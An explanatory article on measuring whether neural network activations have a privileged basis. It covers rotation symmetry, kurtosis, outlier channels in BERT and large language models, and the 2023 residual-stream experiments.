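# Measuring basis alignment with activation kurtosis and related statistics

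## Axes, rotations and what a privileged basis is

At each stage of its computation, a neural network holds a list of numbers called its activation vector. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per number. With two numbers, the space is a plane, and rotating its axes gives the same point different coordinates. The axes in which a network's software stores its activations are its native basis, and it is an open question whether these axes are special or a rotated set would serve as well. The answer matters to researchers who try to work out what a network computes, because the easiest way to study a vector is one coordinate at a time, which is only useful if single coordinates mean something. Several statistics offer evidence on this question. The best known is kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers.

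### The residual stream and the MLP

Most of the work concerns the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and does no processing itself. Each coordinate of the stream is called a channel. Small models have hundreds of channels, and large ones have up to tens of thousands.

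Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate along the stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP layers work on each token alone. An MLP multiplies the stream vector by a matrix $W_{in}$, which gives a vector that is typically four times as long and whose entries are called neurons. It then passes each entry separately through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_{out}$ to bring it back to the width of the stream, and adds it to the stream. A classic choice for the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero; GeLU is a smoother variant.

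In the usual phrase, layers "read from" and "write to" the stream. Apart from a normalization step, both operations are plain matrix multiplications.

### What a rotation changes

To rotate a vector, multiply it by an orthogonal matrix $R$, one for which $R^\top R$ is the identity. This preserves all lengths and angles. (Orthogonal matrices include mirror images as well as rotations proper, which makes no difference to anything below.)

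Applying ReLU to each coordinate of the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entry, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU depends on the axes. It clips along particular directions, which a rotation changes. The only orthogonal transformations that commute with ReLU (the order of the two operations makes no difference) are those that reorder the neurons. Smooth elementwise functions such as GeLU also commute with reordering, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses this fact in its proof that a model's weights can be disguised without changing its output.

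Linear reading, by contrast, gives the same result when the vector and the weights are rotated together. Suppose a layer reads the vector (1, −1) with the weights (3, 1), multiplying entry by entry and adding up: 3 − 1 = 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns the vector into (1.41, 0) and the weights into (1.41, 2.83), and the sum is still 1.41 × 1.41 + 0 = 2, up to rounding. Writing works the same way, since rotating two vectors and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then rotating the sum.

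For a whole MLP layer, leaving normalization aside for a moment, the argument takes one line. The layer sends the stream vector $x$ to $x + W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x)$, where $\sigma$ is the elementwise function. Replace $x$ by $Rx$, $W_{in}$ by $W_{in}R^\top$ and $W_{out}$ by $RW_{out}$:

$$Rx + RW_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}R^\top R x) = R\,\bigl(x + W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x)\bigr).$$

The layer's output is the old output, rotated, and its neurons still receive $W_{in}x$, as they did before. Attention layers also read and write through matrices, so the same change works there. If we apply it to every layer with one shared $R$, rotate the initial token vectors, and undo the rotation in the final matrix that turns the stream into predictions, the model computes the same function with different numbers in its channels.

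The one complication is that a transformer normalizes the stream before reading it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation does not change, and *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that the symmetry is exact for networks that use it. LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each channel by its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the native axes. Because both steps are linear, *SliceGPT* merges them into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves an RMSNorm network that computes the same function. This lets its compression method rotate the stream so that the least active directions line up with individual channels, then delete those channels. The method can remove up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of the model's performance on zero-shot tasks.

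Without any merging, LayerNorm broke the rotation symmetry only slightly in a randomly initialized transformer of about a million parameters. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, rotated the model and recorded the largest change in its next-token predictions. One shared rotation caused essentially no change with RMSNorm and a very small change with LayerNorm. Using a separate random rotation for each matrix caused a much larger change, as expected, because the argument needs the same $R$ everywhere. An untrained network is a weak test, because the per-channel scales of a LayerNorm normally all start at one. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a trained model with an RMSNorm-like normalization, and its loss hardly changed.

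### Privileged by the architecture or by the training

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues defined a privileged basis as one where some aspect of the architecture, such as ReLU, encourages a network's features to align with the axes. By this definition, the neurons of an MLP have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. Elhage and colleagues added that it makes little sense to look for meanings in the stream's individual channels.

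A basis is privileged if something in the architecture or the training treats it differently from its rotations. This definition is more useful than one based on the architecture alone, because the training procedure may favour some axes even where the finished function does not.

The optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, is usually suspected of creating a privileged basis. Optimizers use the gradient, a list of how fast the error changes as each weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. If the weights rotate, the gradient and the step rotate with them, and *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves that the whole path of training rotates too. Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, keeps a running average of the squared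 gradient for each weight and divides that weight's update by the square root of this average. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces Adam's dependence on the axes to the squaring, because squaring the entries of a vector and then rotating it gives a different answer from rotating first. For example, suppose the gradient for two weights is (5, 0) in the original axes and (3, 4) in rotated axes. SGD steps in the same direction whichever axes are used. Adam's first step evens out the sizes of the nonzero entries, so it runs along (1, 0) in the original axes but along (1, 1) in the rotated ones, which is a different direction. Only reordering the axes or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam. Optimizers that rescale each weight's update separately are called diagonal optimizers.

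So a transformer can have a rotation-symmetric residual stream and still develop special channels during training. Whether Adam causes this is an empirical question.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The basis is privileged" is a claim about how a network is built or trained. "Features lie along the axes" is a claim about what the network has learned, and "a few channels are unusually large" is a claim only about size. It is easy to treat the first claim as if it established the second, or the third as if it established either of the others.

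A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image, though there is no agreed definition. Each feature is commonly thought to correspond to a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation basis-aligned if every feature's direction has a single nonzero entry, and so lies along one axis, and partially basis-aligned if every direction has only a few nonzero entries. They note that a privileged basis does not guarantee basis alignment. One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Five features cannot each have their own axis in a two-dimensional space, even if the activation function encourages alignment. Superposition is one explanation for why many MLP neurons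 respond to several unrelated things.

A stream can have unusually large channels without having its features aligned with the axes. For example, it could contain a thousand features in random directions plus a constant value of 50 in channel 7. None of the thousand features lies on an axis, but channel 7 is still strong evidence that something has singled out the native axes. Without such a preference, a large component would point in a random direction and contribute about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length to each of $d$ channels, or roughly a thirty-sixth in a stream of 1,280 channels. Features can also be perfectly aligned when no channel stands out. This happens if each channel carries exactly one feature, and all the features are equally strong and always either +1 or −1.

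Real transformers have outlier channels, a few coordinates with values many times larger than the rest. These channels are good evidence for a privileged basis but much weaker evidence about where the other features lie.

### Kurtosis in plain terms

The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. Kurtosis uses the fourth power: average the fourth powers of the distances from the mean, then divide by the square of the variance. The division removes the units, so doubling every number leaves the kurtosis as it was. A Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, has kurtosis 3, and many authors subtract that 3 and report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian. Three vectors of twelve entries show the range:

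| Vector | Variance | Kurtosis | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: six entries of 1, six of −1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Gaussian-like: 2, 1, 1, six zeros, −1, −1, −2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| One spike: 12 and eleven zeros | 11 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

In the last vector the mean is 1, so the spike lies 11 away from it and each zero lies 1 away. The fourth powers are 14,641 for the spike and 1 for each zero, so the spike supplies 99.9% of the total and the other entries barely affect the kurtosis. *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P* (Westfall, 2014) argues that the only unambiguous meaning of kurtosis is the extremity of the tails, that is, outliers or the tendency to produce them. Textbooks long described it as the "peakedness" of a distribution, and *Severe problems with kurtosis* (Vidmar and Vratanar, 2025) still finds that reading in introductory courses.

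Kurtosis is useful here because it depends on the axes. Any two vectors of equal length are rotations of each other. The spike vector and a vector with six entries of 3.46 and six of −3.46 both have length 12, so some rotation turns the first into the second, lowering the kurtosis from 10.1 to 1. A random rotation usually makes the entries of a high-dimensional vector look roughly Gaussian, so the point of comparison is 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian.

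### Three ways to slice the activations

A network's activations at a given layer form a matrix with one row per token and one column per channel. Here is a small invented example.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 11 |
| Token 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 13 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 11 |
| Token 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Token 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
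| Token 6 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 13 |

Channel F is large for every token, and channel E is inactive except at token 4. Kurtosis across channels is calculated one row at a time. For token 1 it is 3.9, close to the maximum of 4.2 for six numbers, and nearly all of that is due to channel F. Kurtosis across tokens is calculated one column at a time. For channel F it is 1, the lowest possible value, because subtracting the channel's average of 12 leaves only deviations of plus and minus 1 in equal number. For channel E, which contributes little to most rows, it is 4.2. Pooling all 36 entries gives 3.8, but this value mixes the two effects and can't be used to tell which one produced it.

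Neuroscientists have drawn the same distinction for real neurons. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* separates lifetime sparseness, which is how selectively one unit responds across many stimuli, from population sparseness, which is how small a share of the units responds to one stimulus. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, a study of responses in a visual area of the brain, compares kurtosis computed both ways. The two calculations differ in sample size as well as meaning, because the number of channels in the network fixes the length of a row, while researchers can lengthen a column by running more tokens.

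Elhage and colleagues (2023) computed the kurtosis of each token's residual stream vector, a row of the activation matrix, and then averaged over tokens. Other researchers compute kurtosis over columns, each holding one dimension's values across tokens, or over all entries pooled together. Two papers can therefore report different values of "activation kurtosis" for the same layer and both be correct.

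## Rotation tests and outlier counts before 2023

Researchers tested whether a network's axes are special well before anyone computed the kurtosis of a transformer's residual stream. The first tests were on image classifiers, and two of them had opposite results.

### Random directions in image classifiers

A common way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. If they all contain bicycle wheels, the neuron probably has something to do with wheels. This method assumes that neurons are better directions to examine than any others. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested that assumption.

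The activation of neuron $i$ on image $x$ is the inner product $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and $e_i$ is the unit vector along axis $i$. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random vector $v$, which gives a random weighted sum of all the neurons, and collected the images for which this sum was largest. They tested a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, using images from outside the training data. The top digits for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and those for another shared a round stroke at the bottom. The top digits for random directions looked just as consistent. For one direction, they shared a loop at the lower left. The results for photographs looked similar. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the native basis is no better than a random one for inspecting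 a layer, and that the meaning is in the space as a whole. They based this on a few rows of images, which they judged by eye and did not score.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, devised a score. They assembled a set of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. A neuron in a convolutional layer has a separate value at each position in the image, so it can be treated as a crude detector that marks the regions where its value is high. The procedure has four steps:

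1. For each neuron, find the value that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
2. In every image, mark the regions where the neuron is above that value.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked and labelled regions share by the area that either of them covers, with both areas summed over the dataset.
4. If the best concept scores above 0.04, count the neuron as a detector for it.

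The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. Bau and colleagues computed this score for the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classified scenes. They then multiplied the layer's activations by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ and scored the 256 new coordinates in the same way. The number of concepts fell by 80%. If all directions were equally interpretable, the particular concepts would have changed but their number would have stayed about the same. They also rotated the layer in small steps, using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and the number fell as the rotation grew.

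The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it. A network can also learn to use the rotated features directly. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier on top of a rotated layer and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Both networks lost detectors in every comparison, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more.

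### Why the two studies could disagree

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images with the highest activation along each direction, while Bau and colleagues scored each direction over a whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues give an example where this difference matters. In the rotated layer, the best detector for heads was a mixture of many neurons. Its top images looked highly consistent, but over the full dataset it matched the labelled heads less well than the best single neuron did.

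We should expect the top images in almost any direction to look alike, because a trained network gives similar images similar activation vectors, and the images furthest along a random direction will often be neighbours. Rotation preserves the distances between vectors, so it does not change this pattern. Looking at top images is therefore a poor test of whether a layer's axes are special, though it is a reasonable test of whether the layer groups images by meaning.

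The score has weaknesses too. A direction that tracks a real property isn't counted if the dataset has no label for that property. The cutoff can also exaggerate a difference, because a direction whose score falls from 0.05 to 0.03 no longer counts as a detector. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs gave the same ranking of networks, but the 80% drop is in a count, and the average match between directions and concepts may have fallen by less. Their result is still the better evidence about basis alignment, because they applied the same measure to both sets of axes.

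One would also expect this result from the architecture, because AlexNet's neurons pass through ReLU, which privileges their axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, later tested this cause directly by building small image-reconstruction networks whose activation functions privileged a different set of directions from the native axes. Bird swept a narrow cone through the planes between the privileged directions and counted how many activation vectors fell inside it. After training, the vectors clustered along or opposite the privileged directions and not along the native axes.

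When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's values during training, the number of detectors dropped markedly while accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspected that standardizing the neurons makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns.

### Kurtosis as a sign of sparse coding

None of these studies used kurtosis. It came to this subject from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to know why cells in the visual cortex respond to the patterns they do. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, contrasted two possible answers. A compact code represents images with as few cells as possible, much as principal component analysis keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. A sparse distributed code keeps all the cells, each of which is as likely as the others to respond across the whole range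 of images but unlikely to respond to any particular one.

In a sparse code, each cell is nearly silent most of the time and occasionally very active, so its responses have heavy tails. Field proposed using kurtosis to identify such a code. Across 55 natural scenes, kurtosis peaked when the model cells were tuned to about the same range of spatial frequencies (coarse or fine detail) as cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Olshausen and Field then optimized for sparseness instead of only measuring it. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) explains that seeking sparse responses to natural images can account for the main properties of simple cells in the visual cortex, each of which responds to an edge at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field were especially interested in overcomplete codes, which have more units than the input has dimensions, much as superposition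 involves more features than dimensions.

In this literature, "sparse" could refer to lifetime sparseness (measured over the columns of an activation matrix) or to population sparseness (measured over its rows). According to Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), earlier experiments and models treated the two as interchangeable until Willmore and Tolhurst pointed out in 2001 that they needed separating. The two measures can give very different values. For recordings from the temporal cortex of monkeys, *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* gives a mean kurtosis of 3.50 for single neurons and 12.51 for populations.

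Willmore and Tolhurst proposed a third measure, dispersal, which *A distributed code for color in natural scenes* uses alongside both kinds of kurtosis. Dispersal compares the standard deviations of the units' responses, after dividing them by the largest and sorting them. If a few are near one and the rest near zero, a few units account for most of the variation. Dispersal would overlook a unit whose value is always large and hardly changes, much like some channels later found in language models, because its standard deviation is small.

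Researchers had applied measures of this kind to artificial networks by 2017, when *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* computed the kurtosis of single units over 2,000 photographs and used a different measure of sparseness for whole layers.

### Searching for the least Gaussian axes

The link between kurtosis and rotation comes from signal processing. When two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the voices without knowing the weights, assuming only that the original signals are statistically independent and not Gaussian. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) explains the method through the central limit theorem, by which a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves.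 A mixture of the voices is therefore closer to Gaussian than a single voice, so ICA finds a voice by searching for the combination of recordings that is furthest from Gaussian, with kurtosis as the classical measure of that distance.

After some preliminary rescaling to remove correlations and equalize variances, all that remains is to find the right rotation. A small example shows how kurtosis identifies it. Take a signal that is 0 nine times in ten and otherwise +3.16 or −3.16 with equal chance. Its variance is 1 and its kurtosis is 10. Now take two independent signals of this kind and rotate the pair by 45 degrees, so that each new coordinate is an equal mixture of both. For two independent signals with mean 0 and variance 1, the kurtosis of such a mixture is

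$$\frac{\kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 6}{4},$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the two original values. Here that gives (10 + 10 + 6)/4 = 6.5. Light-tailed signals move towards 3 from the other side: two signals that are always +1 or −1 have a kurtosis of 1, and their mixtures have a kurtosis of 2.

If the signals are Gaussian, the formula gives a kurtosis of 3 before and after rotation, so the method fails. Two independent Gaussians with equal variance form a round cloud of points, which rotation doesn't change. Hyvärinen and Oja note that no method can then recover the original axes from the data, although recovery still works if only one component is Gaussian.

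Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for unknown axes, whereas researchers who study basis alignment already know the native axes and want to find out whether they are special. If a network kept independent, rarely active features on separate axes, rotating the activations would lower the kurtosis of each coordinate over many inputs. This test can't detect Gaussian features, however well they line up with the axes. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is another difficulty because basic ICA assumes as many measurements as sources.

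### Outlier channels in BERT

The work on language models began with a different concern, how much of a network can be deleted. Earlier studies had found transformers remarkably tolerant of pruning. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found an exception in BERT, a family of models that learn to predict hidden words in a text. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, which has a learned scale and a learned bias for each channel. Kovaleva and colleagues flagged a channel if, in at least half of the layers, both numbers were at least three standard deviations from the average over channels. They relaxed these limits for two of the six models they examined, so the criterion is partly a matter of judgement.

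In the standard model, BERT-base, the criterion picks out two of the 768 channels, numbers 308 and 381. Setting their scales and biases to zero in all twelve layers changes 48 parameters out of more than a hundred million. This raised the model's loss (average prediction error) from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random channels raised it only to 2.31. Zeroing the 48 parameters associated with the largest biases anywhere in the model gave a loss of 3.42, so size alone did not account for the damage. Channels 308 and 381 stood out because they were extreme in layer after layer.

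Kovaleva and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT from scratch to see when such channels appear. The scales and biases began to spread out after about 50,000 steps, around when the loss started to fall, and one channel of 512 ended up beyond three standard deviations on both. They also noticed that two published copies of BERT-base with the same configuration had outliers in different channels and with different signs, so nothing in the design reserves a particular channel for them. This fits the stream's symmetry under reordering and sign flips, but it doesn't explain why the outliers occupy single channels.

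### The threshold of 6

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, came across the same channels while trying to make models smaller by using 8-bit integers, which run from −127 to 127, instead of 16-bit numbers for matrix multiplication. The simplest method divides the range of the data into equal steps, with the largest entry at 127. If the largest entry is 3.5, each step is 0.028. If one channel holds a value of 60, each step is 0.47, and every entry smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude rounds to zero. Giving each token its own scale helps little, because the outlier channel is large for nearly every token.

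They solved this by handling any channel containing a value of 6 or more in 16-bit arithmetic, and everything else in 8-bit. They chose 6 because treating all values of at least that size as outliers stopped the loss of accuracy. It is therefore an engineering threshold, and exceeding it is not by itself evidence of basis alignment. Unlike kurtosis, it also depends on the scale of the activations.

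Dettmers and colleagues counted a channel as an outlier only if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and for at least 6% of token positions. They chose the 25% and 6% thresholds so that their smallest model would have just one outlier channel. They looked at the inputs to the attention layers' projections and to the first matrix of each MLP, in ten models from three software frameworks. Seven of the models show the trend. Perplexity, in the third column, measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

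| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier channels | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median value of the commonest outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
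| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

The number of outlier channels grows slowly, from one to seven as the models grow about a hundredfold. The outliers spread more abruptly, reaching every layer and three quarters of token positions between 6.0 and 6.7 billion parameters. Simpler 8-bit methods also start to break down in this range. At 13 billion parameters, the simplest method gave a perplexity of 19.08, worse than its result with the model half that size, while the mixed method matched the full-precision perplexity of 12.45.

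Dettmers and colleagues call the change a phase shift, but they also found that it looks smooth when plotted against perplexity. The smooth account seems safer, because the two models on either side of the jump come from different groups and use different software. The Fairseq family also has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters to show how sudden the change was.

Setting the outlier channels (at most seven) to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by 0.1%. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six channels. Nearly all the outlier channels took values of only one sign. In a sparse code as Field meant it, a unit is usually near zero and occasionally large. These channels are close to the opposite, because they are large at most positions.

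### Why single channels?

Outlier counts can detect large components only if they lie on or near an axis. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which has about 4,096 channels, a component of length 40 in a random direction would add only about 0.6 to a typical channel, far below the threshold of 6. The counts did find outliers, so something must distinguish the native axes from other directions.

LayerNorm is an obvious possible cause of basis alignment in BERT. It acts on the stream itself, with a separate scale and bias for each channel, so training can enlarge one channel by adjusting two numbers, but it can't do the same for a direction that mixes several channels. However, Kovaleva and colleagues also found sensitive channels in GPT-2, where LayerNorm acts only on the copy of the stream that each layer reads. In the largest GPT-2 they tested, disabling one channel raised the loss only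 from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six raised perplexity more than 300-fold. GPT-2's learned LayerNorm scales can be merged into neighboring weights, as in *SliceGPT*, though they could still influence how the model trains.

Kovaleva and colleagues wrote that it was not clear why the outliers emerge, and the question was still open in January 2023, when the AI safety company Conjecture published a survey of GPT-2's activations and weights. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* describes a residual stream whose values look nearly Gaussian, apart from a few extreme channels that stay the same across tokens and layers. The weight matrices also looked nearly Gaussian, without comparable outliers, although the LayerNorm parameters did have them. Conjecture suggested that the extreme channels might act as a large constant offset, help with normalization, or serve as scratch space for values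 that the model does not need. Any of these might explain why the residual stream has a large component, but none explains why that component lies on a single channel, since a direction spread evenly over all the channels could serve the same purpose.

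## The 2023 kurtosis test of the transformer residual stream

In March 2023, two months after Conjecture's survey, three researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* to try to explain why the outliers lie on single channels. They set aside the question of what the outlier channels do and asked what makes the native axes different from any others. Two of the researchers, Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah, had worked on the 2021 paper that described the residual stream as having no privileged basis, so the outliers were a problem for their theory.

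In the blog post *llm int8 and emergent features*, which is openly more speculative than the *LLM.int8()* paper, Dettmers (2022) proposed that transformers use outlier channels to remove features they don't need. If a channel always holds about −60, a layer can give it a positive weight, which adds a large negative number to a neuron's input, and the activation function turns the result into zero. This works best if every layer uses the same channel. Dettmers found that about 60% of layers did so in models of 2.7 to 6 billion parameters, and all of them did from about 6.7 billion. The proposed mechanism would be a good reason for the layers to share a direction, but not for that direction to be an axis, because a layer can read a mixture of all the channels as easily as it can read one.

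### Counting outliers in a small model

Elhage and colleagues ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels, and counted the channels in each layer that ever held a value above 6 in magnitude. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, and the number grew with depth. A single large value anywhere in the batch was enough for a channel to be counted, so these counts aren't comparable with the one or two outlier channels that Dettmers and colleagues had found in GPT-2 models.

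A count like this depends heavily on the scale of the activations. If every channel held Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1, the whole batch, about 168 million values per layer, would probably contain none beyond 6. With a standard deviation of 2, every channel would contain hundreds. Elhage and colleagues checked that a threshold of 6 picked out only the extreme tails in their models, and that other thresholds gave similar results. But they wanted a measure with no threshold to tune.

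The model's size is open to objection, since Dettmers had warned against generalizing from transformers below 6.7 billion parameters to larger ones. That warning matters less here than it would for claims about what outliers do in large models, because small models already have the large values on particular channels that need explaining.

### From random directions to a kurtosis of 3

Elhage suggested kurtosis as the measure, and Olah worked out why it should equal 3 when no basis is privileged. The argument runs as follows:

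1. If nothing distinguishes the axes, each feature has a random direction in the residual stream.
2. To draw a random direction in $d$ dimensions, draw $d$ independent numbers from a Gaussian and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. This works because a cloud of such vectors is perfectly round. Most other distributions would not do: numbers drawn evenly between −1 and 1 fill a cube, so directions towards its corners would come up too often.
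3. A token's vector is the sum of its features' directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. Multiplying a Gaussian by a constant gives a Gaussian, and so does adding independent Gaussians.
4. The coordinates of the token's vector should therefore look like a sample from one Gaussian, and their kurtosis should be about 3.

In symbols, let the token's vector be $x = \sum_i a_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its activation. Each coordinate of a random unit vector is approximately Gaussian with variance $1/d$, so for every channel $j$

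$$x_j \sim \mathcal{N}\Bigl(0,\ \tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i a_i^2\Bigr).$$

The variance differs from token to token but is the same for every channel of a given token. Kurtosis does not depend on scale, so these differences do not affect each token's kurtosis. A single vector gives a slightly noisy estimate, so Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens.

The activations $a_i$ can be arbitrarily sparse here and do not need to be Gaussian. Even if only one feature is active, the coordinates of its random direction look Gaussian.

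The first step is the most open to doubt, because "no axis is special" does not obviously mean "every direction is random". The connection comes from how training starts. The initial weights are usually drawn at random from a distribution that looks the same in any rotated axes. If the architecture and optimizer also work the same way in any rotated axes, training cannot introduce a preference, and a token's vector in the trained model is equally likely to point in any direction. This argument doesn't depend on features or on their directions being independent of one another.

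Elhage and colleagues attached a caveat in a footnote. A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, they wrote, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the activations of the features might themselves be Gaussian. If each channel carried one feature, and all the features had Gaussian activations of similar size, every token's vector would be a Gaussian sample even though the features were perfectly aligned. They thought this unlikely because they expected many features to be sparse. The expectation matters a great deal: if each of the 1,280 channels carried one feature that was active for 1% of tokens, always at +1 or −1, the kurtosis would be around 100. (The other half of the footnote is a little too strong, since a heavy-tailed vector could in principle arise by chance, and there are subtler counterexamples.)

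The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and Elhage and colleagues called the distribution "wildly non-Gaussian". After they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. This result is more a check on the statistic than a finding about the model, because randomly rotating nearly any long vector would give the same value. It does confirm that the heavy tails depend on the choice of axes.

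In *Residual Streams*, an undated reproduction on public models, Ogden found the same pattern in GPT-2 and in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Kurtosis was high in the native basis and about 3 after a random rotation. In these language models, it was already high in the initial token vectors, before the first layer. Ogden also measured ResNets, which are image networks with a residual stream. Their architecture privileges the axes because ReLU acts on the stream, but their kurtosis was lower than that of the language models. The size of the kurtosis is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a network's architecture favours its axes.

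Kurtosis is also a poor guide to how many features are aligned, because a single channel can make it large. If 1,279 channels have Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1 and one more channel has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. Elhage and colleagues were fairly careful about this. In their conclusion, they refer to the "approximate basis-alignment of the outliers" and don't extend the claim to other features.

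### Replacing LayerNorm

LayerNorm was the obvious likely cause of the basis alignment, since it is the one notable operation in a transformer's forward pass (the computation from input to prediction) that depends on the residual stream's axes. It depends on them because it subtracts the mean and scales each channel separately.

Elhage and colleagues removed both. Their replacement divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies the result by a single learned number $\alpha$:

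$$x_i \mapsto \alpha\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}.$$

This version of RMSNorm has a single learned scale, rather than the separate scale for each channel used in most current language models, so the operation is the same in any rotated basis.

Models trained with this replacement performed as well as those with LayerNorm, and their activations had tails at least as heavy. The outliers therefore don't require LayerNorm's dependence on the axes. The experiment doesn't show what LayerNorm does in BERT, where it acts on the residual stream itself.

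### The floating-point hypothesis

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated about another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Transformers usually run on 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. In the standard 16-bit format, the gap is about 0.00006 near 0.1 but about 0.03 near 60. If a layer adds 0.01 to a channel that holds 60, the sum rounds back to 60.

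A network might therefore do better to keep large and small features in different channels. A component of size 60 on a single axis reduces precision only in that channel. Spread evenly over 1,280 channels, it would add about 1.7 to each, and every channel would lose a little precision, because the gap between representable numbers near 1.7 is about 0.001, roughly sixteen times the gap near 0.1. This would explain why the outliers lie on axes as well as why they are large.

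Elhage and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a trained model by rotating its residual stream. They generated a random orthogonal matrix and multiplied it or its transpose into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, which spread the outliers over all the channels. With the new normalization, the rotated model should compute the same function as before, apart from rounding errors. If the model had relied on keeping the outliers apart, its predictions should have become worse.

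On average, the rotations slightly increased the model's test loss, but the differences were negligible next to the loss itself, which was about 3.02 nats (a perplexity of about 20). Training from a different random seed made a much larger difference.

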